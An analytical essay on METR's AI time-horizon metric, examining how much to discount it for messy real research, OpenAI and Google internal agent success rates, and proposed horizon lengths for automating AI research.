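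The models could measure how well each method worked, so unclear scoring does not explain their weak results. They still had to think of the right method. METR's tests point to a similar distinction. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and on Mythos 5.2's strong results in a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. Improving a training program through many small, measurable changes appears to be much easier for current models than discovering a new method.

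Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents two questions from people's unpublished work, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample, the strongest models have improved since July, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approach. But in each study the agents completed the engineering and the results were still not good enough. A longer horizon on METR's tasks would be a good sign that agents would soon succeed if engineering had been the obstacle, but it wasn't, so their horizon could double without changing the outcome.

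### What dividing by a fixed factor assumes

A common way to allow for all this is to divide METR's horizon by a fixed number, often ten. If real work is ten times harder in this sense, a forty-hour horizon becomes one of four hours. A constant discount does not change the doubling time, so it only delays the date at which AI reaches a threshold. The delay is

D × log2(d)

where *D* is the doubling time and *d* the discount. A tenfold discount costs 3.3 doublings, which is 12 months at the doubling time of 3.6 months measured with TH2 and 23 months at the older rate of 7 months.

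A discount that grows also slows the trend. If it doubles every *G* months, the doubling time on messy work follows from

1/D_messy = 1/D − 1/G

The table starts from a forty-hour horizon on METR's tasks that doubles every 3.6 months, with a tenfold discount today.

| How the discount changes | Doubling time on messy work | Time to a 40-hour messy horizon | Time to a 167-hour messy horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
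| Halves every 12 months | 2.8 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Stays at ten | 3.6 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 5.1 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| Doubles every 7.2 months | 7.2 months | 24 months | 39 months |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | No growth | Never | Never |

A single measurement of the discount is not enough to tell which row applies. A constant hundredfold discount and a tenfold discount that doubles every 7.2 months would both delay the forty-hour horizon by 24 months. After that, the forecasts would diverge, because the horizon would grow twice as fast under the constant discount.

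Even if messiness adds the same difficulty to every task, it may not shorten every time horizon by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so a little extra difficulty could cut a 30-minute horizon to 3 minutes, a tenfold discount. The same extra difficulty would cut a five-hour horizon by much less than a factor of ten. A discount measured on tasks of a few minutes is therefore likely to be too large for tasks of several days, unless difficulty flattens out again at greater lengths.

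The effect on the horizon also depends on how steep the success curve is. Dividing the odds by 4 shortens the horizon by a factor of 4 when *b* is 1, but by a factor of 10 when *b* is 0.6. If newer models have flatter curves, as METR's fits for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested, the discount in hours grows even if messiness lowers the models' odds of success by the same factor as before. Part of that flattening came from METR's fitting method, so the discount could appear to grow for the same reason.

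### Is the discount constant or growing?

The main evidence for a constant discount is that trends are similar on METR's messier and less messy tasks. Many of the improvements METR saw in failed runs, such as recovering from mistakes and using tools well, should also help with messy work. Models also went from clearly below METR's bar for designing evaluations to slightly above it within a year, which is at least some evidence that their judgement has improved.

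The gap between tidy and messy tasks may be growing, because reinforcement learning should improve performance faster on tidy tasks, which a program can check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks with harder-to-verify answers. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

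If Naam's conversion of ECI scores into METR horizons is right, the slow growth he reports on OpenAI's internal tasks would also mean that the discount is growing.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, goes further and argues that no meaningful conclusion can be drawn from METR's results. He points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. This low rate is a fair reminder of how much the headline result depends on tidy tasks. But it describes the models of early 2025, and a low success rate does not show that progress is slow. A raw success rate also depends on how long the tasks are, which METR adjusted for when it estimated the effect of messiness.

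Witkin's objections to the human completion times bear more directly on the horizon's growth. He disputes the common reply from METR's defenders that errors in those times change every horizon equally. He argues that a specialist might save little time on a short task but a great deal on a long one. If METR had timed specialists, the long tasks would count as much shorter, and the horizon would appear to have grown more slowly.

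On TH1.1, the horizon doubled six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the short tasks had the right lengths but specialists could do the long ones five times faster, it would have doubled only a little over four times, and the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 days to about 200. Even with that large change, the horizon would still grow more than threefold a year.

METR's observations suggest that the error could be in the opposite direction. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are but hardly affects an eight-hour task. Removing it would lower the horizons of older models most and make the trend steeper.

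On SWE-bench Verified, METR found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. The benchmark's task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the codebase. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference in trend to the easiest tasks, where the estimates were furthest below the time their contractors needed. If the estimates are right for engineers who know the code, the context discount shrinks as tasks get longer, contrary to Witkin's suggestion. But the estimators may simply have been too optimistic about easy tasks, in which case the comparison is not evidence about context.

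Witkin also raises data contamination, since about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions that models may have seen in training. This would exaggerate growth if newer models had memorised more of the solutions than older ones, but would have little effect if all models had benefited equally. He notes that METR paid its contractors by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, and that its confidence intervals left out the uncertainty in the contractors' completion times.

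METR did not comment before Transformer published the article, so its answers have to come from its other work. METR had already acknowledged in its paper that the tasks were unrealistic. It also argued that even a tenfold error would only delay the forecast, but this assumes that the size of the error is constant, which Witkin disputes. The strongest answer to his point about uncertainty came from ErnestScribbler, who is outside METR and found that uncertain human times barely affect the doubling time. That reanalysis could not rule out a bias that differs between short and long tasks.

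Measuring how long specialists take on METR's long tasks would help settle whether the context discount changes with task length. To study messiness, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks over several years and have people judge the results by one standard. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

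## Success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have records of many sessions in which their own researchers give agents open-ended tasks that no evaluator had to design. From enough of these sessions, a company can estimate an internal horizon, the length of task that agents complete at a given success rate in everyday research. OpenAI published success rates from such sessions in September and November 2026, and Google released data on its own use of AI alongside Gemini 4 in October. At both companies, agents do much worse on researchers' tasks than you would expect from METR's horizons.

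### How a company can measure its own agents

METR chooses its tasks and then pays people to attempt them, whereas a company has to infer task lengths and outcomes from its logs. OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines other agents' sessions. For each task, the classifier estimated how long a person would have taken, judged whether the agent succeeded and noted whether the researcher had to intervene. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by estimated length and calculated a success rate for each group.

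Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why an evaluation crashes on long inputs. The log contains the request, the agent's commands, the error messages and anything the researcher typed later. If the researcher has to point the agent to the right configuration file, that counts as an intervention, and if the evaluation then runs, the task counts as a success. If the researcher closes the session without commenting, the outcome may be unclear. OpenAI left tasks with unclear outcomes out of its September figures, along with any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

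The method covers tasks that researchers actually delegate to AI, and no one has to spend a week doing a week-long task to time it. But without people doing the tasks for comparison, the task lengths are only the classifier's estimates. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks don't represent a junior researcher's job. OpenAI thinks success rates could be a more informative measure of research progress than the amount of code, though it says they are complex to develop and validate.

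### OpenAI's figures

In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July across several ranges of task length. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

OpenAI followed this on 18 November with a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) give the same figures for two length bands:

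| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, so the November figures do not continue the September series. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise does not measure only the agents' improvement.

The kind of task made a larger difference than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Part of this gap could come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter, but the gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two length bands. An average horizon for "research tasks" therefore combines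 work that agents mostly do alone with work on which they usually fail or need help.

Researchers use agents heavily despite these low success rates. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, compared with 3.1 in mid-August. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and running time doesn't measure useful output. But the answers fit the earlier calculation that an agent with a success rate of only 12.5% can save time on an eight-hour task, provided that its work is easy to check.

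### Does OpenAI have an automated intern?

OpenAI announced an automated research intern whose tasks can take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of 4-to-8-hour tasks without help. If success keeps falling with task length along the logistic curve through October's two figures, agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks without help.

The definition allows for human direction, which accounts for much of the difference. If more than half of an agent's successes involve an intervention, its total success rate is more than double its unaided rate. For the 4 to 8 hour tasks, the total would be over 26% in March and over 70% in October. The October figure is probably too high, because the share of successes that needed help likely fell as agents managed more tasks alone. Still, it shows that an agent can fail at most day-long tasks by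 itself and complete most of them with a researcher's help.

The choice of tasks also matters, because OpenAI claims only that the system can do "well-defined" research tasks, and a company can give its intern the kinds of work that agents do well. On monitoring, the unaided success rate is already close to the 80% needed for an 80% horizon. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", but the definition leaves judgement to people.

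OpenAI's claim is therefore consistent with its data, but modest. The interventions matter more under the entry-level researcher threshold, which requires full automation. Some of them would not disqualify an agent, since human juniors also ask questions and receive corrections. Judging whether agents need too much help would require knowing how often a junior researcher completes a 4 to 8 hour assignment without intervention. That rate is surely below 100%, but without the actual figure we can't tell how far short of it the agents' 35% falls.

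### An internal horizon from two success rates

The two length bands are enough for a rough internal horizon. Take the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 hours for the second, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness *b* | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
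| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about 5 months. That is slower than the 3.6 months METR found with TH2 but faster than its original 7 months. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, because the curve became flatter. The 50% horizon suggests that agents are improving at research almost as fast as at METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon suggests that they have hardly improved.

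The 80% figure is less reliable. Both bands have success rates well below 80%, so estimating it means extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the first band. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes, even though the agents would have done worse. The 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 hours to 2.4. METR's own 80% horizons have the same weakness, as its results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

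### Naam's comparison

Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He attributes the gap to automatic scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He doesn't fault METR, which he says is working to narrow the gap. He thinks forecasters, who once had only benchmarks, should now rely on the companies' data.

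Comparing the two requires a METR horizon for each recent model, and METR has not measured all of them. Naam fills in the missing horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single benchmark works for both old and new models, since the old ones fail everything on a hard benchmark and the new ones get nearly full marks on an easy one. The ECI links many benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. In its simplest form, the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *i* is

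score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i × (C_m − D_i)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_i is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_i sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the published results. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This kind of statistical model is called item response theory, and Nguyen and Fithian applied it to METR's tasks.

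The ECI has no natural unit. One could double every capability and difficulty and halve every a_i, and all the predictions would stay the same. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. To turn ECI scores into hours, one takes the models that have both a score and a METR horizon and fits a line to them:

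log2(horizon) = α + β × ECI

The line then gives a horizon for any model with an ECI score, including those that METR never tested.

Using the conversion, Naam calculated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026. He calculated that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the two length bands imply for October. A short horizon also fits Google's finding that AI had not significantly sped up its research from end to end.

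Naam also compares each company's internal horizon with the converted horizon of the same model. This comparison is fairer, because a company's researchers may not yet be using the best model in existence. The ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If the internal horizons are the same as before, these models have converted horizons of 6 to 7 hours. For forecasts from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Naam gives ratios of 111 and 114.

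A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant and the doubling time is 3.6 months, agents would reach a given task length on researchers' tasks a year and a half after reaching it on METR's. Naam thinks the gap is growing, and the curves through the March and October figures support this at an 80% success rate. At 50%, the gap grew much less. METR's trend implies 3.9-fold growth in seven months, compared with 2.6-fold on OpenAI's tasks.

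### Is the converted horizon too long?

Naam lists three objections he has received: the ECI might be the wrong measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies in his data, and some of the researchers' tasks might be impossible.

The first objection gives some reason to doubt the 26.7 hours. When a new model scores well above any that METR has measured, a small error in the slope of the conversion becomes a large error in hours. Suppose the last measured model has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and a new one scores 12 points higher. The new model's horizon is 32 hours if horizons double every 3 points, but 16 hours if they double every 4.

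METR measured a 50% horizon of about forty hours for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of 3 to 10 hours, depending on which ratio between the two applies. If the best models of September were no better than GPT-6 Astra, Naam's figure is about three to nine times too long, and the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 133-fold to between 15-fold and 50-fold. This supports his complaint about people who extend METR's trend through the ECI. It also means that much of the 133-fold gap is between the extrapolation and METR's own results, rather than between METR's results and real work.

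This problem affects the matched ratios less, since 6 to 7 hours is a plausible 80% horizon for a strong model of 2026. They would still be wrong if the ECI and METR's horizons shared a bias. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that both showed an acceleration in 2024, which may come from a shared flaw rather than two independent confirmations. Such a flaw would support Naam's case, however, because both kinds of benchmark would then exaggerate progress.

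### Is Anthropic simply ahead?

If Anthropic's models were much better than OpenAI's and Google's, data from those two companies would be weak evidence of what the best AI can do. That difference could explain some of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best models from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares the same model's benchmark and internal results.

There is also little sign of such a large lead. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same ECI score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites an earlier graph by Naam that placed Anthropic's Mythos model not far off the ECI trend. These comparisons don't show whether Anthropic's agents are better at unscored research than their benchmark results suggest.

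Naam says he cannot test this because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls the company's redactions in METR's assessment irresponsible. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. This figure cannot be used to calculate a task horizon because it is not a success rate.

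### Which tasks do researchers delegate?

Researchers assign more ambitious work as agents improve. At OpenAI, delegation of higher-level and longer tasks became more common during 2026. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If October's three-hour tasks were harder than March's, agents improved by more than the success rates show.

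Researchers may also have learned which tasks suit agents, which would have the opposite effect. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks in a band are like monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and the rest are like inference code, with 25%. The average is 36%. If researchers raise the share of monitoring tasks to two fifths, the average rises to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring would have to go from none of the tasks to nearly two fifths of them to produce almost the whole rise from 23% to 46%. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily account for some of the rise.

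The choice of tasks also affects the success rate. When an attempt takes only a minute of typing, it makes sense to try tasks at which the agent will probably fail, and a researcher running four agents at once can make many such attempts. The success rate then depends partly on how willing researchers are to risk failure. But they keep the tasks they consider hopeless for an agent, such as deciding what the team should work on. The internal horizon therefore describes only the delegated part of the job, and the horizon for the whole job could well be shorter.

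None of this is likely to produce a 33-fold gap. For that to happen, researchers would have to give agents tasks far harder than their length suggests, at every length, even though they benefit from choosing tasks that agents can complete.

### Impossible tasks and unclear outcomes

Some research tasks are impossible even for an excellent human researcher, such as reproducing a result that was a fluke or speeding up code that already runs as fast as the hardware allows. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent's success rate could exceed 80%, and the 80% horizon would be zero however capable the agent was.

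Dividing the October success rates by the share of tasks that are possible corrects for this. The table assumes that the share of impossible tasks is the same at both lengths:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the others | 80% horizon on the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

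If 30% of tasks are impossible, correcting for them makes the 80% horizon nearly five times as long, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to a 7-fold one. The objection is therefore serious for comparisons at 80% but weaker at 50%, where the same correction lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 2.6. However, 30% is a lot for tasks that researchers considered worth assigning. The classifier could also count an agent as successful when it shows that a request cannot work, in which case such tasks would not lower the success rate.

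Tasks with unclear outcomes could shift the results in either direction. If the classifier could not judge 30% of the tasks in a band and agents succeeded at 46% of the others, the true rate would lie between 32% and 62%. Open-ended tasks are the most likely to have unclear outcomes, because it is easy to tell whether a crash has stopped, while an explanation for a surprising result may take weeks to confirm. Agents tend to do worse on open-ended tasks, so leaving them out probably makes agents look better than they are. If so, the true gap is wider than Naam's.

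### Whose hours does the classifier estimate?

Random errors in the estimated lengths make the 80% horizon too short. If the classifier puts some easy one-hour tasks in the 4 to 8 hour band and some hard ten-hour tasks in the 2 to 4 hour band, the success rates of the two bands move closer together and the fitted curve becomes too flat. If the true steepness in October were 0.9 instead of 0.66, with the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 29 minutes, which is less than twice the fitted value.

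Naam's internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes both fall within the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks. If researchers' tasks behave the same way, a slightly better agent could have a horizon of 30 minutes, and the 133-fold gap would shrink to 53-fold. A gap in hours therefore exaggerates the gap in ability for horizons this short.

For a systematic error to close the gap alone, the classifier would have to rate tasks that take people 66 hours at two hours, a 33-fold error. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered in METR's human times shifts the horizons by a factor of only 2.3. An AI that guesses times from a log might do worse than that, but any researcher who looked at a few examples would easily notice a 33-fold error.

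However, METR counts a newcomer's hours, and the classifier may be estimating someone else's. OpenAI describes its figure only as the time a human would take, and someone reading a log from inside the company might picture a colleague who knows the code. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on short issues, so these ratios apply better to an internal horizon of minutes than to week-long projects. Twelve minutes of an insider's time would then equal 1 to 3.6 hours of a newcomer's, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

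Only this objection could close most of the gap by itself, and combined with a moderate share of impossible tasks, it could close nearly all of it. But it would not make the agents more useful. If an agent fails at an insider's twenty-minute task because it lacks context, someone who has the context still has to do it.

METR's own results also give reason to expect a gap of about this size. In its original suite, the horizon was about eight times shorter on the messiest tasks than on tasks of average messiness, and missing context shortens it by a further factor of at least 5. Multiplying the two gives roughly 40, close to Naam's 33 and 41, although both factors are rough and they partly overlap. Naam's ratios are therefore weak evidence that METR measured its tasks badly, and much better evidence that a forty-hour horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to an hour or two of a researcher's ordinary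 work at the same success rate.

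## The horizon lengths proposed as the automation point

Proposals for the horizon at which AI would automate AI research, or at least its coding, range from tens of hours to ten years. Most use METR's measure of task length, so each of these depends on how much its author allows for the differences between METR's tasks and a researcher's ordinary work.

### Tens of hours and one month

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues thought "substantial AI R&D automation" was likely once the best models' horizon reached tens of hours. They did not derive this figure or specify a success rate. They mentioned it to explain why the trend might speed up, since automated research would bring longer horizons sooner. The forecast has held up fairly well. By the time the best 50% horizons reached about forty hours, OpenAI had announced its automated research intern, and METR attributed most of the recent acceleration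 at Anthropic to AI. But "substantial" automation is much weaker than full automation, so the forecast does not put the entry-level researcher threshold at tens of hours.

The paper's other figure is one working month, or 167 hours, at a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues based it on the time new employees need to become productive and on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. He wrote that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for each task would necessarily exceed them at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. This argument is weak support for a month on METR's scale, because Ngo's AI has to beat people in every field, while METR's has to complete half of a set of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

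For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Four described a path from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more that AI handles alone. The 40 hours refer to real research, so a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite does not mean that AI has reached the end of that path.

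### Twenty hours as a level METR considered too low

METR used a horizon to rule out automation when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. One danger it considered was AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, but METR also wanted to cover what OpenAI might develop in the next six months. It combined the uncertainties in the current horizon and its growth rate, assumed that OpenAI might have had similar models internally for 60 days, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too short for a tenfold speed-up.

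METR's main reason was the time people spend on oversight. To make a researcher ten times as fast, an agent has to cut the human time per task to a tenth. Reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents to do nearly all of the engineering with minimal oversight. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than one in five day-long tasks. METR also expected agents to do worse in real settings than on its tasks.

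METR thus did not expect automation at a horizon of 20 hours, but that figure is not an estimate of where automation begins. The best models have since passed 20 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is twice that long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, close to METR's worst case for OpenAI in April. METR's reasoning about oversight may still hold for these models, but the horizon alone no longer rules out a tenfold speed-up.

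### The superhuman coder in AI 2027

The longest proposal comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. By its definition, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. The required horizon covers only the ability to do the work, and the forecast adds about four months for speed and cost.

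Lifland started with the real work of an AI company, measured by how long it takes the best people with strong incentives. He thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of six months on this work, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. Converted to METR's tasks, his estimate became ten years, or 20,000 working hours. The twentyfold increase accounts for the poor feedback in real projects, and for METR having timed people who were less skilled than the best engineers and new to the code. He also considered that some of METR's scoring is unrealistically strict, which would lower the requirement, but gave this less weight.

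His interval on METR's tasks runs from one month to 1,200 years. Nobody could set a 1,200-year task, so the upper end only indicates how far METR's trend might have to continue before AI can do real coding jobs. The twentyfold allowance does not look excessive now. Naam compared the same models on benchmarks and on internal tasks at OpenAI and Google and found gaps of 33-fold and 41-fold, although these comparisons concern much shorter tasks.

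Jurkovic required a horizon of only 1.5 months at 80% success, with an interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. He considered ten years a sensible upper bound on the horizon needed. He thought an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years, because METR's contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. This argument is weak, because METR considers that figure artificially low. He also expected that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues. He may well be right, but an AI that needs their input has not fully automated the work.

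Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80% partly because METR already published data for that success rate. METR's task lengths come from successful attempts, which tend to be the fast ones, so Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that an AI with the same mix of skills as human staff would match those times in somewhat less than half of its attempts. The AI systems of 2025 had much more uneven skills, and extra time did little to help them with tasks they had failed. For such systems, the required rate might be above 90%. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a lower rate because they expected a superhuman coder to be better at planning and correcting mistakes.

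### Adding up the gaps separately

Lifland and Jurkovic also made a second forecast that does not put every difficulty into the horizon. It begins with the date when AI would do about as well as the best people on RE-Bench, and then adds the time needed to close each gap between that AI and a superhuman coder. The first gap is the step up to completing month-long coding projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests. Lifland's median for it was 18 months of progress at the pace of 2024. These are the median estimates for the gaps after that, in the same unit, including those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch:

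| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland gave this method significantly more weight than the simple extrapolation. The method is easier to criticise because someone who thinks AI will learn to work without tests sooner can change that estimate and keep the rest.

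The gaps in the table can also be converted back into a horizon. Excluding cost and speed, Lifland's gaps add up to 17.6 months. At the forecast's doubling time of 4.5 months, that is about four doublings, so his one-month requirement becomes roughly 15 months. Jurkovic's gaps give about 5 months, and FutureSearch's give over 140 years. Adding medians understates the totals somewhat, but these results show how sensitive a horizon requirement is to judgements about a few gaps, and even Lifland's two methods differ by a factor of eight.

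### Why the lengths differ

| Proposal | What the length marks | Success rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2025 | A level too low for a tenfold speed-up of researchers | 50% | 20 hours |
| Kwa and colleagues | Substantial automation of AI research | Not stated | Tens of hours |
| Four interviewees of Field and colleagues | Research projects that AI handles alone | Not stated | 40 hours or more |
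| Kwa and colleagues | Large economic value and possibly catastrophic actions | 50% | 167 hours |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 80% | 240 hours |
| Lifland, real work | Superhuman coder | 80% | 1,000 hours |
| Lifland, METR's tasks | Superhuman coder | 80% | 20,000 hours |

Part of the range comes from differences in the success rates used. If a 50% horizon is five times as long as an 80% horizon, Jurkovic's requirement is equivalent to 1,200 hours at 50%, and Lifland's to 100,000 hours, or 50 working years. Converting to a 50% success rate therefore widens the gap between METR's month and Lifland's figure.

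The milestones also differ. A superhuman coder has to match a company's best engineers in every area of coding, which is far more than an entry-level researcher does, but it does not have to choose or interpret experiments. Since December 2025, the AI Futures Project has used a lower milestone, the automated coder, in its AI Futures Model, which extrapolates METR's trend to estimate when that milestone will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which a company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. This is Cotra's parity milestone applied to software, and a company could reach it while people still do work that AI cannot.

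Horizon length also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It predicted much shorter 90% horizons on these tasks, more like hours or days. If that is right, AI could far exceed METR's one-month mark on easily checked software and still be unable to do a junior researcher's job. A company using one of the lengths in the table would have to specify the mix of tasks as well as the success rate.

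People also disagree about what makes a long task hard. If a six-month project is a chain of week-long tasks, an AI that does each of them reliably and can check the results needs a horizon of only a few weeks. But a long project may require skills that none of the week-long tasks require, such as noticing in the third month that a decision from the first was wrong. An AI would then need a horizon close to the length of the longest projects in the job. Jurkovic's requirement is closer to the first view, particularly since he allows for input from colleagues. Lifland's six months of real work represents a very difficult coding project that the AI must complete as a whole.

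### From a length to a date

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the time until it reaches a target is

months = D × log2(target / current)

The table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR thought it could measure reliably with TH1.1. It uses METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the older one of 7 months.

| Target at 50% | Doublings | Months if D = 3.6 | Months if D = 7 |
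|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| 167 hours, a working month | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |
| 20,000 hours, ten working years | 10.3 | 37 | 72 |

GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of forty hours, has already reached the first target. From there, a one-month horizon is about 7 or 14 months away and a one-year horizon about 20 or 40 months away, depending on how fast horizons grow.

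The projected date depends on the logarithm of the task length, so large disagreements about length become smaller disagreements about dates. Ten working years is 500 times as long as forty hours, but the trend grows from forty hours to ten working years in 32 months at the recent rate, or 63 months at the older rate.

A forecast for a threshold defined at an 80% success rate has to start from the model's 80% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon might be 3.5 hours. At the recent growth rate, Jurkovic's 240 hours would then be 22 months away and Lifland's 20,000 hours 45 months away. Starting from 16 hours instead would make both dates about eight months too early.

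### If each doubling comes sooner than the last

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *D* months, *n* doublings take

10 × D × (1 − 0.9^n)

months. This total can never exceed 10 × *D*, however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the horizon would therefore become infinite after three years.

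Under this kind of growth, a longer required horizon delays the predicted date much less, so someone who expects such growth can require a very long horizon and still predict that AI will reach it soon. Starting from 16 hours, AI would reach a one-year horizon in 19 months, compared with 25 at a constant rate, and a ten-year horizon in 24 months instead of 37. Even Lifland's upper limit of 1,200 years would take 30 months instead of 62.

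Lifland put the probability of faster-than-exponential growth at 45%, and Jurkovic put it at 40%. Their conceptual argument is that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan and correct a month's work already has most of the skills needed for two months' work. They were unsure whether this applies to AI, which so far had solved tasks more through knowledge than through general reasoning. They gave slower-than-exponential growth a 10% chance, which could happen if AI had to train extensively on tasks of each new length.

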